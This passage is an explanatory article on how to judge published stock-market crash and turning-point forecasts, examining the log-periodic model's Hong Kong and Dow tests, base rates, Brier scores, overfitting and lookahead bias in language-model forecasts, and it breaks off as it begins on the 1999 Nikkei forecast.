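# Track Records of Published Market-Crash and Turning-Point Forecasts

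## What a turning-point forecast claims and how it can be checked

A market-crash forecast is a published prediction that stock prices will soon fall steeply. It is one kind of turning-point forecast, a prediction that a long rise is about to become a long fall, or that a long fall is about to end. Newsletter writers, bank strategists and economists often issue such forecasts, and since the 1990s a few physicists have too. Some come true. In January 1999 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette forecast that the Nikkei, the main index of Japanese shares, would change direction, and it did. They used the log-periodic model, a formula in which a price follows a power law with swings that speed up before a critical date or slow down after it. Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, complained that some critics still attributed the result to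 luck.

One successful forecast does not show that a forecaster has skill, because stock markets fall sharply every few years whether or not anyone predicts it. Judging skill requires comparing the forecaster's record with the one an unskilled person would have built by making the same kind of forecast.

### Drawdowns, crashes and turning points

A drawdown is the fall in a price from a peak to the following low, as a percentage of the peak. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, closed at 3,386.15 on 19 February 2020 and at 2,237.40 on 23 March, a drawdown of 33.9% in 33 days. Sornette and Johansen use the word more narrowly, for an unbroken run of days on which the price falls. Under their definition, a single day of rising prices ends a drawdown, so a year-long decline counts as many small ones.

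A crash is a large drawdown over a short time, but sources disagree on how large and how short. Wall Street calls a drop of 10% from a high a "correction" and one of at least 20% a "bear market", with no time limit on either (Veiga 2026, *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*). In *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, a study of 30 countries, Barro and Ursúa count as a crash any cumulative return of −25% or worse over several years, after inflation. Sornette and Zhou, in *Predictability of large future changes in major financial indices*, call defining a crash a "delicate and still only partly resolved task". They object that existing lists omit falls that any professional investor would recognise and include others that people dispute.

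A turning point is the date at which a lasting rise changes into a lasting fall, or the reverse. Nobody can identify one on the day, because it takes time to see whether the change lasts. The S&P 500 reached a high on 6 October 2026 and had dropped 11.6% by 22 November (Ro, 2026, *Dear Diary, November 2026 has been brutal*). Over the following week it gained 5.6%, its best week since April 2025 (AP, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out erratic week*), which left it between 6% and 7% below the high. 6 October will count as a turning point if the index falls much further, but not if it soon sets a new record. A forecaster who claimed in November to have called the October top was therefore claiming success before anyone could know whether it was a turning point.

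### One price series, many counts

A single series shows how much the definition matters. *Stock Market Historical Tables* (Yardeni, Abbott and Quintana, 2022) lists every fall of 10% or more in the S&P 500 from May 1928 to October 2022, with peak and trough dates. Here are those falls by size and time from peak to trough.

| Time from peak to trough | Falls of 10% or more | Falls of 20% or more | Falls of 30% or more |
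|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | 55 | 22 | 13 |
| One year or less | 44 | 13 | 5 |
| 100 days or less | 26 | 4 | 2 |

The same 94 years contain 55 crashes under one definition and two under another. The fall of 1987, probably the most famous crash since 1929, narrowly misses the bottom row because it took 101 days to reach its low. Five falls that began in 1976, 1990, 1998, 2011 and 2018 stopped between 19% and 20%, so lowering the threshold by one point would raise the number of bear markets from 22 to 27.

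Two counts of market falls can differ even when they use the same threshold. Fox Business' *History of bear markets since 1929* cites Ned Davis Research figures of 95 falls of 10% or more and 25 of 20% or more in the same index since 1928. Since the prices are not in dispute, the counts presumably differ because they use different rules for deciding when one fall has ended and the next has begun.

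Mishkin and White (2002), in *U.S. Stock Market Crashes and Their Aftermath*, handled speed differently. They looked for falls of at least 20% within one day, five days, one month, three months and one year. They chose 20% because the market fell slightly more than that in October 1929 and October 1987, which everybody accepts as crashes. In the Dow Jones Industrial Average, another index of large US companies, the one-day and five-day windows include only 1929 and 1987. A month adds the slide of 1930 to 1932, three months add 1907, 1937 and 1962, and a year adds many more, including 1903, 1917, 1920, 1970 and 1974.

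The choice of index also affected Mishkin and White's list. They included 1990 because of the NASDAQ, an index with many smaller and high-tech firms, which lost 28.0% in the year to October, while the Dow and the S&P 500 lost 14.7% from June. The 14.7% comes from month-end prices; in the daily closes that Yardeni and colleagues use, the S&P 500 lost 19.9% that summer and autumn. Mishkin and White also used some judgement, leaving out NASDAQ falls of over 20% in 1982 and 1984 partly because Wall Street has no "folklore" of a crash in those years.

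### What a forecaster has to fix in advance

None of this does any harm as long as the definition comes before the outcome. The trouble starts when the forecaster, or an admirer, picks the definition afterwards. A checkable forecast therefore needs all of the following at the moment of publication:

- The index. In 1990 a forecast of a 20% fall would have come true on the NASDAQ and failed on the S&P 500.
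- The currency, and whether inflation counts. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national markets and found that the US had the fifth-smallest fall in local currency, but ranked only 11th once he restated the returns in a common one.
- The direction. A "change of regime", a phrase that Sornette and Zhou use alongside "crash", leaves room for outcomes that are hardly falls at all.
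- The size, the starting level, and whether daily or month-end closes count. Sornette and Zhou list among their successes an alarm in July 1997, which came three months before a one-day drop of 7% and then a plateau.
- The dates, meaning the earliest and the latest day on which the event may arrive.
- The result that would count as failure.

A forecast that can be checked might read, "Between now and 30 June 2027 the S&P 500, in dollars, will close at least 20% below its close of 6 October 2026, and if it does not, I was wrong." By contrast, David Trainer, the head of the research firm New Constructs, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the bubble in AI stocks "is popping and it has much further to go" (quoted in Veiga). Trainer gave no index, size or date. Almost any later fall would support his claim, and after a rise he could still say that the rest of the fall was to come.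 He may well be right, and people normally talk to reporters this way, but nobody can score his forecast.

"A crash is coming sooner or later" is a poor forecast because it is nearly certain to come true. The chance of being right depends on the deadline. Based on the dates in Yardeni and colleagues' list, a forecast made on a random day between the market peaks of May 1946 and January 2022 that a fall of 20% or more would begin within a year would have been right about 16% of the time. With a five-year deadline it would have been right 65% of the time, and with a ten-year deadline 93%.

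These percentages are base rates, meaning how often an event happens in periods of a given length, whether or not anyone forecast it. A base rate is a natural benchmark, a simple forecast that takes no skill and that a forecaster must beat. The right benchmark also depends on when the forecaster makes the prediction. According to the research firm CFRA, as quoted by Veiga, the S&P 500 has had 25 corrections since 1946 that stopped short of a bear market and 14 that turned into one. Someone who waits until the market is down 10% to predict a bear market therefore has about a 36% chance (14 in 39) of being right without any skill.

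### Hits, false alarms, misses and correct silences

Once the terms are clear, every period falls into one of four categories. An alarm is a hit if the event follows and a false alarm if it doesn't. An event with no alarm before it is a miss. Periods with neither are correct silences, which get the least attention but are usually the great majority.

Sornette and Johansen ran the log-periodic model on Hong Kong's stock index from January 1980 to December 1999, divided into 120 two-month periods. The model gave nine alarms, five of them before a crash or a strong correction. It gave no alarm before one large fall, of about 25% in July and August 1990.

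| | Crash | No crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5 hits | 4 false alarms | 9 |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 110 correct silences | 111 |
| Total | 6 | 114 | 120 |

Sornette and Johansen worked from past prices, so their results are a retrospective count, not a record of advance forecasts. Scoring the alarms also required judgement. Two of them were followed by falls of about 15% in 1992 and 20% in 1993, which Sornette and Johansen conservatively scored as false alarms. Counting both as hits would have given seven hits and two false alarms.

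The share of crashes called is five out of six, or 83%. That share alone does not show skill, because someone who sounded the alarm in all 120 periods would have called all six crashes while also raising 114 false alarms. The economist Paul Samuelson made the same point in 1966 with a joke that Barro and Ursúa quote: "Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions". The indexes had predicted all five recessions, but four of their nine warnings were false.

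Five of the nine alarms were correct. Sornette and Johansen rightly object to comparing that record with a coin toss, because a crash came in only 5% of the periods, so nine alarms placed at random would have hit fewer than 0.5 crashes on average. They put the probability of getting five hits that way at 3.8 in a million. Their figure holds only if nobody chose or adjusted the model with those crashes in view, which is hard to ensure when the crashes have already happened.

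Accuracy, the share of periods the forecaster got right, is the least useful measure. Here it is 96% (115 of 120), but a forecaster who never issued a warning would have scored 95%.

### The error diagram

Earthquake researchers face the same problem. In 1990 one of them, Molchan, introduced the error diagram, which accounts for both forecasters who always warn and those who never do. It plots the share of events missed on the vertical axis against the share of time under alarm on the horizontal axis. A forecaster who never warns is at the top left, and one who always warns is at the bottom right. The review *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) explains that random guessing gives the straight line between those two corners, since random alarms that cover 30% of the time will catch about 30% of the events. Forecasts with skill fall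 below the line, and a perfect forecast is at the bottom left corner.

In Sornette and Johansen's Hong Kong counts, alarms covered nine of 120 periods (7.5%) and missed one of six crashes (17%). Random alarms covering the same amount of time would have missed about 92% of the crashes.

A common summary of such a point is the prediction gain, the share of events caught divided by the share of time under alarm. Guessing gives a gain of 1, and the Hong Kong counts give 11. A single lucky hit can make the gain large. If one alarm covers 1% of the time and happens to catch one crash out of five, the gain is 20. *ANADEF* (2026), a paper on earthquake alarms, warns about this inflation in small samples and recommends using the difference between the two shares instead of their ratio.

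Most methods produce a varying score, and the user decides how high it must be to count as an alarm. Sornette and Zhou built an index of this kind for the Dow, covering 1902 to 2003. It was above 0.2 for 13.0% of the time, above 0.3 for 9.5% and above 0.4 for 4.7%. Each threshold gives one point on the diagram, and together the points trace a curve. Which threshold to use depends on what mistakes cost. An investor who can buy cheap insurance against a fall will accept many false alarms, while one who has to sell everything at each alarm will want very few.

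Sornette and Zhou's index could signal half of the drawdowns of 15% or more in advance with alarms in force very little of the time. Signaling all of them required alarms somewhat less than 40% of the time. Both results are far better than random guessing, though Sornette and Zhou had trained the index on three of the century's crashes. They also found too few drawdowns of 20% or more to say anything meaningful about the largest falls, which people most want to forecast.

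### Forecasts stated as probabilities

An alarm is all or nothing. A more careful forecaster might say that there is a 20% chance of a crash in the next two months, and no single outcome can prove that wrong. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, dealt with the same difficulty in weather forecasting at the US Weather Bureau, and his solution was to score a whole series of forecasts at once. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is

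$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave on occasion $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose that crashes happen in 5% of periods and that a forecaster who knows nothing else gives a probability of 5% every time. The squared error is 0.95² = 0.9025 when a crash comes and 0.05² = 0.0025 when none comes. The forecaster's score is the average squared error, 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475. That looks close to the perfect score of 0 but takes no skill, so a forecast has to score below 0.0475 to improve on it. Always forecasting 0% scores 0.05, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

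A forecaster with some skill might flag ten of 100 periods as dangerous and catch two of the five crashes, four times the number expected by chance. If she forecasts a 20% chance of a crash in those ten periods and 5% in the rest, her Brier score is 0.045, slightly better than the benchmark of 0.0475 from forecasting 5% every time (lower is better). If she instead forecasts 60% in the flagged periods, her score is 0.061, worse than the benchmark. Even in the first case her advantage is only about 0.002, and it would take a very long record to distinguish that from noise.

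### Why these claims stay hard to test

Crash forecasters do not have long records. By Yardeni and colleagues' dates, the S&P 500 has begun a fall of 20% or more about once every four years since 1928, and one of 30% or more about once every seven. A forecaster with a thirty-year career will live through perhaps seven bear markets. Someone with no skill who spends one year in three under alarm, choosing the years at random, has a 17% chance of catching at least four of the seven. Among six such people, one on average will do so and appear highly skilled.

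Adding more countries does not fully solve the shortage, because markets tend to crash together. Roll found that 19 of his 23 markets declined by more than 20% in October 1987. A forecaster who had warned that September of a worldwide crash could have claimed 19 hits for one correct forecast. Roll called the episode exceptional because returns in different countries are usually only modestly correlated, but crash forecasts have to be tested on these exceptional months.

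Market forecasts, unlike earthquake forecasts, can change the event they predict. Sornette and Johansen describe three possible outcomes of a justified crash warning. If nobody believes it, the market crashes anyway, and critics may still call the forecaster lucky. If everybody believes it, they all sell, and the warning causes the crash. If just enough people believe it to sell a little early, the bubble deflates without a crash, and the warning is counted as a false alarm even though it was justified.

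A published crash forecast can influence whether investors sell, so it can come true even if the theory behind it is false, or fail even if the theory is true. When a predicted crash doesn't happen, the forecaster can also claim that the warning prevented it. This is possible, but the claim needs evidence that many investors heard the warning and sold because of it, which a newsletter writer will rarely be able to provide. Forecasters can avoid this problem by fixing the text of a forecast in a form that others can verify later and keeping it secret until the date has passed.

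## Fitting models to past crashes

In an ex post fit, unlike a forecast fixed in advance, the researcher already knows the outcome and can keep adjusting the model to past prices until it matches the crash. Most of the early evidence for the log-periodic model came from such fits to Wall Street in 1929 and 1987, Hong Kong in 1997 and many other bubbles.

Even a very close fit is weak evidence, since a flexible enough curve can follow almost anything. The mathematician David Bailey illustrates this with six data points and a fourth-degree curve that passes almost exactly through all of them. The curve has five adjustable numbers, so its closeness to six points is almost no help in predicting where a seventh would fall. Fitting seven numbers to 2,000 daily stock closes is less reliable than the amount of data suggests, because each close is nearly the same as the one before and the series contains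 only a handful of large swings for the curve to match.

A more useful check is how often the model fits just as well when no crash follows. In *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum (2001) randomly picked a trivial dip in the S&P 500, a fall of 0.84% in December 1985, and fitted a log-periodic curve to the 17 months before it. The curve accounted for 94% of the variation in the logarithm of the index, compared with 93% for the same kind of curve before the large fall of 1974 and 97% to 98% before those of 1987, 1997 and 1998.

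Sornette and Johansen replied that they would never have accepted the 1985 fit, because one of its parameters was far outside the range they allow. This is a fair answer, but it means that a close fit is no longer strong evidence for the model, and the case for the model depends on the parameter values.

### The formula and its seven parameters

The log-periodic formula is

$$\ln p(t) = A + B\,|t-t_c|^m + C\,|t-t_c|^m \cos\left(\omega \ln|t-t_c| + \varphi\right)$$

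where $p$ is the price and $t$ is time. The other seven symbols are the parameters, which the researcher adjusts to bring the curve as close as possible to the actual prices.

- $t_c$ is the critical time. Before it the formula describes a bubble, and after it an antibubble, a long decline whose swings slow down.
- $A$ is the logarithm of the price at the critical time, when the other two terms shrink to zero.
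- $B$ sets the size of the overall rise. It is negative in a bubble, so that the price climbs towards its final level from below.
- $m$ sets the shape of the rise. When it is between 0 and 1, the price climbs more and more steeply and the slope becomes infinite at the critical time, but the price itself stays finite.
- $C$ sets the size of the swings around that rise.
- $\omega$ sets how quickly the swings speed up. From each crest of the cosine to the next, the time remaining shrinks by the factor $e^{2\pi/\omega}$. If $\omega$ is 7, the factor is about 2.45, so there might be crests 1,000, 408, 166 and 68 days before the critical time.
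- $\varphi$ moves all the crests closer to the critical time or further from it, without changing the factor between them.

Some studies fit the price itself instead of its logarithm, and the January 1999 forecast for Japan used a longer version with more parameters.

### The herding theory

Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit (1999), in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, derive the formula from a theory in which traders copy the friends and colleagues in their network. At any moment each trader is either a bull or a bear, and sides with most of their contacts unless some private impulse outweighs their influence. While imitation is weak, bulls and bears roughly balance. As it strengthens towards a critical level, larger and larger groups come to share one opinion, until a small disturbance can make a huge number of traders sell at once.

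Physicists have found that the sensitivity of many systems grows as a power law near a critical point. Johansen and colleagues assume that the same is true of a crash's hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the crash comes now, given that it has not come yet:

$$h(t) \approx B'(t_c-t)^{-b}, \qquad 0<b<1$$

Investors who could lose a fraction $\kappa$ of their money in a crash will hold shares only if the price meanwhile rises at the rate $\kappa h(t)$ to compensate them for the risk. The price therefore accelerates because a crash is becoming more likely. Integrating this rate gives $\ln p = A + B(t_c-t)^m$ with $m = 1-b$, which is the formula without its swings.

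Explaining the swings requires a further assumption, that traders form groups within groups, from individuals up to pension funds and currency blocs. The network may then look the same only at certain magnifications, such as powers of 2.4, a property physicists call discrete scale invariance. It appears in the equations as a cosine of the logarithm of the time remaining.

In this theory the critical time is only the most probable date of a crash. The crash can come earlier, and there is some chance that the bubble ends without one. Johansen and colleagues have to allow for that chance, because if a crash were certain, rational investors would all sell beforehand and the bubble could not exist. The way a single bubble ends therefore cannot refute the theory.

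Under the theory, the fitted price must never fall before the critical time, because a hazard rate can't be negative. Brée and Joseph (2010) tested this in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*. They found that the fitted curve does fall at some point in 18 of 30 fits that Johansen and Sornette had published, and concluded that the proposed mechanism can't explain those fits. Sornette and Zhou later made a rising curve a condition of the fit. Von Bothmer and Meister had already tried this on the Dow from 1912 to 2000. Their version gave warning in only 65 of the 229 three-year windows that were followed by a crash within a year.

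The pattern could still be real even if this explanation is wrong. But without a theory to support it, the only way to judge it would be to compare how often it appears before crashes and at other times.

### Similar values from crash to crash

Johansen and colleagues fitted the formula to four stock market crashes and four sharp falls in currencies between 1929 and 1998. The factor by which the swings shorten was between 2.2 and 2.8 in seven of the eight cases and 3.4 in the other, the dollar's fall against the Swiss franc in 1985. They wrote that such agreement "cannot be accidental". The exponent $m$ varied more, from 0.19 to 0.60.

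They also ran two checks on whether these values turn up by chance. In one, they simulated 1,000 price histories with GARCH, a standard statistical model in which turbulent days come in clusters but traders do not herd. The best fits to 66 of the histories had parameter values similar to those before the real crashes. Johansen and colleagues discarded 64 of these because they did not look like the market before 1929 and 1987, mostly because they contained only one or two swings. Sornette and Johansen later reported the result as two qualifying cases in 1,000, which gives 99.8% confidence that GARCH cannot produce the pattern. Counting all 66 gives about 93%. The difference comes entirely from judging which histories resembled the real markets, though a rule requiring at least three swings would be reasonable if they had fixed it beforehand.

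In the other, stronger check, Johansen and colleagues picked fifty 400-week windows at random from the Dow between 1910 and 1996. Eleven gave fits about as close as those before 1929 and 1987, and six of the eleven also had similar parameter values. All six came from the periods before the crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987, and the researchers had not known about the 1962 crash. But fifty windows of nearly eight years overlap heavily within 86 years, and the six windows precede only three crashes. The parameter values had come from the 1929 and 1987 crashes, so the only new evidence is the 1962 crash.

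### Feigenbaum's test and the reply

Neighbouring prices are nearly identical, so Feigenbaum's main test used daily changes instead. In the herding theory, the expected price follows the formula, so the daily changes should show the swings too. Feigenbaum fitted a nine-parameter version of the formula to 1,958 daily changes in the logarithm of the S&P 500, from January 1980 to the end of September 1987. The extra parameters let the rhythm of the swings change far from the critical time.

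The swing term was 4.5 standard errors from zero. That would be overwhelming evidence by textbook tables, but the tables assume better-behaved data than stock prices. Feigenbaum therefore simulated 20 random walks and fitted the formula to each. One produced a swing term at least as strong, which suggests that chance alone would do so about 5% of the time.

Feigenbaum then dropped all data after 5 June 1986, which the paper calls the last year but is nearly 16 months. The formula now fit five of 20 random walks as well as it fit the real data, so a fit this good would arise by chance about 25% of the time. The best fit put the critical time at 19 June 1986, two weeks after the data stopped and 16 months before the crash. When Feigenbaum kept the rhythm and critical time from the full-data fit, the formula fit 14 of 20 random walks as well as the real data. Feigenbaum concluded that the formula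 had captured something in the final year, which need not have been log-periodic.

Sornette and Johansen called this naive because they thought Feigenbaum had discarded the most important data. The signal is strongest close to the critical time, and physicists try hard to measure as near to it as they can. Sornette and Johansen would also have rejected the June 1986 fit, because the parameter for when the rhythm changes came out at 1,285 years. They said their own forecasts used data ending at most a few months before the critical time.

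The point about critical phenomena is reasonable but doesn't help a forecaster much. In June 1986 nobody could know that the bubble had 16 months left to run, and a critical time two weeks away is just what a user of the method would look for. The 1,285 years would have been a good reason to ignore the fit if the rule had been public. Sornette and Johansen admitted that their earlier papers had not set out a precise method, and wrote that they were "obviously not going to divulge our technique and methodology for crash prediction".

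Feigenbaum's evidence is also weak. The difference between one match in 20 and five in 20 could be luck, and a few thousand simulations would have given a clearer answer.

### The Hong Kong scan, alarm by alarm

The Hong Kong scan, which produced nine alarms and five hits, was a better test than fitting one crash at a time because it also covered the quiet periods. Sornette and Johansen fitted the formula to an segment of about 18 months from the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index, then moved the segment forward by one trading week and fitted again, roughly a thousand times. A fit could raise an alarm only if $m$ was between 0.1 and 0.8, $\omega$ was between 6 and 9, $B$ was negative, and the critical time was between one week and about ten weeks after the last price. Fits to neighbouring segments also had to agree.

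The table lists the nine alarms alongside the crashes that Brée and Joseph identified with a fixed rule. They counted a peak as the start of a crash if the index had not been higher in the previous 262 weekdays and it then fell 25% within 60 weekdays.

| Alarm in force | What followed, according to Sornette and Johansen | Their score | Nearby peak on Brée and Joseph's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to early September 1981 | Fall of about 30% | Hit | 17 July 1981 |
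| May 1984 | Fall of about 30% | Hit | None |
| March to April 1985 | No large fall | False alarm | None |
| Late August to late October 1987 | Fall of about 50% | Hit | 1 October 1987 |
| Late April to mid-May 1989 | Fall of about 35% | Hit | 15 May 1989 |
| July to early September 1991 | One-day fall of about 7% | False alarm | None |
| May to July 1992 | Fall of about 15% | Marginal, false alarm | None |
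| October to November 1993 | Fall of about 20% | Marginal, false alarm | 4 January 1994 |
| August to September 1997 | Fall of about 35% | Hit | 7 August 1997 |

The gap between alarm and fall varies. The 1987 alarm began about a month before the peak and was still in force in late October, when the crash was under way. The 1989 and 1997 alarms began within three weeks of their peaks. The 1981 alarm came about three weeks after the peak. It was useful, because someone who sold on it would have avoided a fall of about 30%, but it did not forecast the turning point. Sornette and Johansen also say that the alarms do not depend on whether the fit gets the critical time right, so a hit means only that a large fall followed.

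### How the 3.8 in a million holds up

Sornette and Johansen treat the alarms as a draw from an urn, which they call "crash roulette". The urn contains $N = 120$ balls, one for each two-month period, and $n_c = 6$ of them are red, for the crashes. Someone draws $r = 9$ balls without looking, one for each alarm. The probability that exactly $k$ of them are red is given by the hypergeometric distribution:

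$$p_k = \frac{\binom{n_c}{k}\binom{N-n_c}{r-k}}{\binom{N}{r}}$$

There are about 10.5 trillion ways to draw nine balls from 120, and about 40 million of these include exactly five red ones. Dividing gives Sornette and Johansen's probability of 3.8 in a million, or about one in 260,000. They also considered the possibility that they had overlooked some crashes. The probability rises to 13 in a million with one more miss and to 250 in a million with five more.

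The arithmetic is correct, so any weakness must be in the inputs. Nine balls stand for 18 months under alarm, but the alarms were in force for about 13 months. Each alarm also allowed the critical time to fall up to ten weeks after the last price, and adding those weeks brings the total to nearly three years, or 14% of the period. Random alarms covering 14% of the time would catch at least five of six crashes about once in 3,000 attempts. That probability is much higher than one in 260,000, but still far too low to attribute the result to luck.

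A more serious problem is that Sornette and Johansen took the accepted ranges from earlier fits. They supported the range for $\omega$ with the swings before eight Hang Seng crashes, and three of those crashes, in 1987, 1989 and 1997, are also among the five hits. They describe the scan as "out-of-sample", but it was not for these three. Without these hits and their alarms, there are two hits from six alarms in 117 periods, three of which had crashes. The chance of doing at least that well by luck is about one in 150.

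That leaves 1981 and 1984. If the 1981 alarm counts as late because the peak had passed, only one hit remains, and the chance of at least one hit rises to about one in seven. The result is therefore either fairly impressive or unremarkable, depending on how the 1981 alarm is scored.

Sornette and Johansen did the scoring themselves, and not always in their own favour. Their paper lists January 1994 among the Hang Seng's crashes, yet they scored the alarm a few weeks before it as false. They also list the November 1980 crash, but counted it as neither a hit nor a miss in the scan. Scoring by Brée and Joseph's list again gives five hits, with 1993 in place of 1984, and one miss, the 1980 crash. The total of five therefore does not depend on generous scoring, unless the 1981 alarm was too late to count.

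Brée and Joseph also fitted the formula to the bubbles before all 11 crashes on their list, from 1970 to 2008, and compared the best fits with the ranges given in later papers, 0.15 to 0.51 for $m$ and 4.8 to 7.9 for $\omega$. The best fit was inside both ranges for seven of the 11. Only three of the crashes, those of 1981, 2000 and 2007, had played no part in setting the ranges, and of these only 2007 had a best fit inside both. Its critical time came one day after the last price, but the data ended at the peak, which nobody could have recognised as the peak on the day.

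Changes in the accepted ranges matter too. Sornette and Johansen published fits to eight complete Hang Seng bubbles. For the four that ended in 1971, 1978, 1987 and 1989, $\omega$ is below 6, so those fits would not have qualified as alarms under the rule the two researchers used in the scan.

### How well a fit fixes the date

The log-periodic model is attractive because it gives a date, but prices determine that date only loosely, as the Nasdaq's crash in 2000 shows. *Critical Market Crashes* (Sornette, 2003) shows two fits to the logarithm of the index up to its peak of 10 March 2000, with typical errors of 0.061 and 0.063. One puts the critical time at the end of April and the other at the start of April. The parameter $A$ is the fitted logarithm of the index at the critical time, and its values of 9.5 and 8.8 imply levels of roughly 13,000 and 6,600, though the Nasdaq never closed above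 5,133 in that bubble.

Brée and Joseph found something similar for the 1980 Hong Kong crash. Three fits had typical errors of 35.0, 35.6 and 37.0 points on an index of 1,655, and their critical times were 52, 26 and three days after the peak. Sornette and Johansen's published fit was close to the third, which had a slightly larger error than the other two but the critical time closest to the actual crash.

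*Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (Brée, Challet and Peirano, 2010) explains why adding or removing a few prices can greatly change a fitted model's critical time. The model is "sloppy", meaning that large changes in some combinations of its parameters barely affect the closeness of fit. For the 1987 Hang Seng crash, the fit was at least a billion times more sensitive to some combinations than to others, and the critical time was among the parameters that affected it least.

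Brée and colleagues then tested the method on 1,000 artificial price series, which they generated from the formula itself with realistic noise added, so the log-periodic model was true by construction. From about 60 trading days before the crash, the estimated critical time was correct on average across all the series. A real forecaster has only one series, however, and for a single series the standard deviation of the estimate was about half the time remaining. With 60 trading days to go, the 95% range therefore runs from today to 120 trading days ahead, or about six months. Brée and colleagues expected the method to do worse in real markets, since they had based the artificial series on the crash that the formula fits best. They also found that leaving out the log-periodic swings made the estimated date only slightly less precise, although Sornette and Johansen had argued that the swings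 make the date estimate precise.

Brée and colleagues also examined a later claim about false alarms. Researchers using the model had identified five bubbles in the S&P 500 between 1950 and November 2008, and reported that all five preceded well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues counted every fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks as a crash and found 12 in the same period. Only two of the five bubbles preceded any of these crashes.

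*Everything You Always Wanted to Know about Log Periodic Power Laws* (Geraskin and Fantazzini, 2011) reviews the early criticism of the model, the extensions that respond to it, and alternative ways to fit and diagnose the model. But better fitting does not increase the number of crashes available to test the model.

*Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) applies the model to Iran's stock market, which had a crash in 2020 and a bubble in 2023, but relies on earlier studies for evidence that the model can forecast ex ante. It also lists the S&P 500's fall in early 2020 among the model's successes. This is an odd example because, in the theory, crashes build up inside the market, and a pandemic set off this one. Sornette argues that outside shocks only trigger collapses that were already due, which may be true but is very hard to check.

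*When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) applies a stricter test outside finance, checking that the swings are really there before relying on the formula. On artificial data, the check found no swings when there were none, found them in 85% of runs when they were 2% as large as the underlying power law, and found them every time at 5% or more. In simulated collapses that were not built to be log-periodic, the formula fitted badly and gave no reliable early warning. The paper concludes that the formula is the wrong tool when the data contain few cycles. This may well apply to market bubbles, because with $\omega$ at 7, an 18-month segment ending a month before the critical time contains little more than three swings.

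### Backtest overfitting

Investors meet the same problem when they test a trading rule on historical prices, which is called backtesting. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) defines overfitting as trying many variations of a rule on the same data. The best variation tends to exploit chance patterns in that data, so it often performs poorly on new prices.

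How many variations are too many depends on the length of the data. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment divided by the volatility of its returns. A ratio of 1 over a year is respectable. They ask how good the best of $N$ worthless strategies will look by luck alone, and how many years of data it takes to keep that figure down to a chosen level $S$:

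$$\text{years} \approx \left(\frac{(1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right]+\gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}e^{-1}\right]}{S}\right)^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577 and $Z^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $S = 1$, testing seven variations requires two years of daily data, and testing 45 requires five. If more variations are tested on the same amount of data, the best one will probably have a Sharpe ratio above 1 even if all of them are worthless. A computer can run a thousand variations in moments, but testing that many requires more than ten years of data.

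Bailey and colleagues show that when past price moves influence later ones, an overfitted strategy can be expected to lose money on new data rather than break even.

In the Hong Kong setting, a rule with no predictive power that raises nine alarms will catch at least three of the six crashes about once in 190 attempts, so trying 130 unrelated rules gives an even chance of finding one that does. For an even chance of finding one that catches five, it would take about 180,000 rules. Blind trial and error therefore does not plausibly explain Sornette and Johansen's five hits.

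Adjusting a rule while looking at the crashes is much quicker than blind trial and error, and some of the fits involved such adjustments. Brée and Joseph report that Johansen and Sornette moved the starting date of four of their eight Hang Seng bubbles by between two months and three years. In five cases they fitted the price where the model's assumptions called for its logarithm. Each choice may have had a good reason, but the total number of variations is unknown. According to Bailey, nobody can assess the risk of overfitting in a backtest without knowing the number of trials, which Sornette and Johansen do not report.

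### Forecasts from memory

Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, have added a new version of the problem. Researchers now use them to forecast prices and economic figures, and often test them on past years. But text from 2024 includes many accounts of the March 2020 crash. If a model trained on that text is asked to forecast the stock market as of January 2020, it may reproduce what happened from those accounts, even if nobody has tuned it to that crash.

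In 2025 Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu tested for this by asking a language model to recall specific past values of economic and financial variables. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model often reproduced almost exactly the figures from before its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Hiding identifying details in the question did not prevent recall, and neither did telling the model to use only what was known at the time. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) points out that a valid backtest requires the forecaster to have only the information available on the date of the forecast, and that such recall breaks this basic condition.

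*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* offers a statistical test of how much of a model's apparent forecasting ability comes from memory. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) reduces the role of memory by testing models mostly on data from after their training cutoffs, where exact recall is impossible. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) also limits recall, by having models estimate economic indicators before the official figures are released.

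These live tests work well for monthly statistics, which build up a record within a year or two. They take much longer for crashes, which are usually years apart, so a test covering the year after a model's cutoff will usually contain none.

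## One success examined: the January 1999 forecast for the Nikkei

Fits to past crashes cannot show whether the log-periodic model can forecast anything. Its supporters' strongest evidence is a forecast for Japan published in advance. By January 1999 the Nikkei had lost close to 60% since its record high at the end of 1989. On 25 January Johansen and Sornette posted a preprint, *Financial "Anti-Bubbles"*, on the Los Alamos server, a public archive of physics papers that records the date of each upload. They fitted a log-periodic curve to the index from its 1989 high to 31 December 1998 and extended the curve past that date, where it rose.

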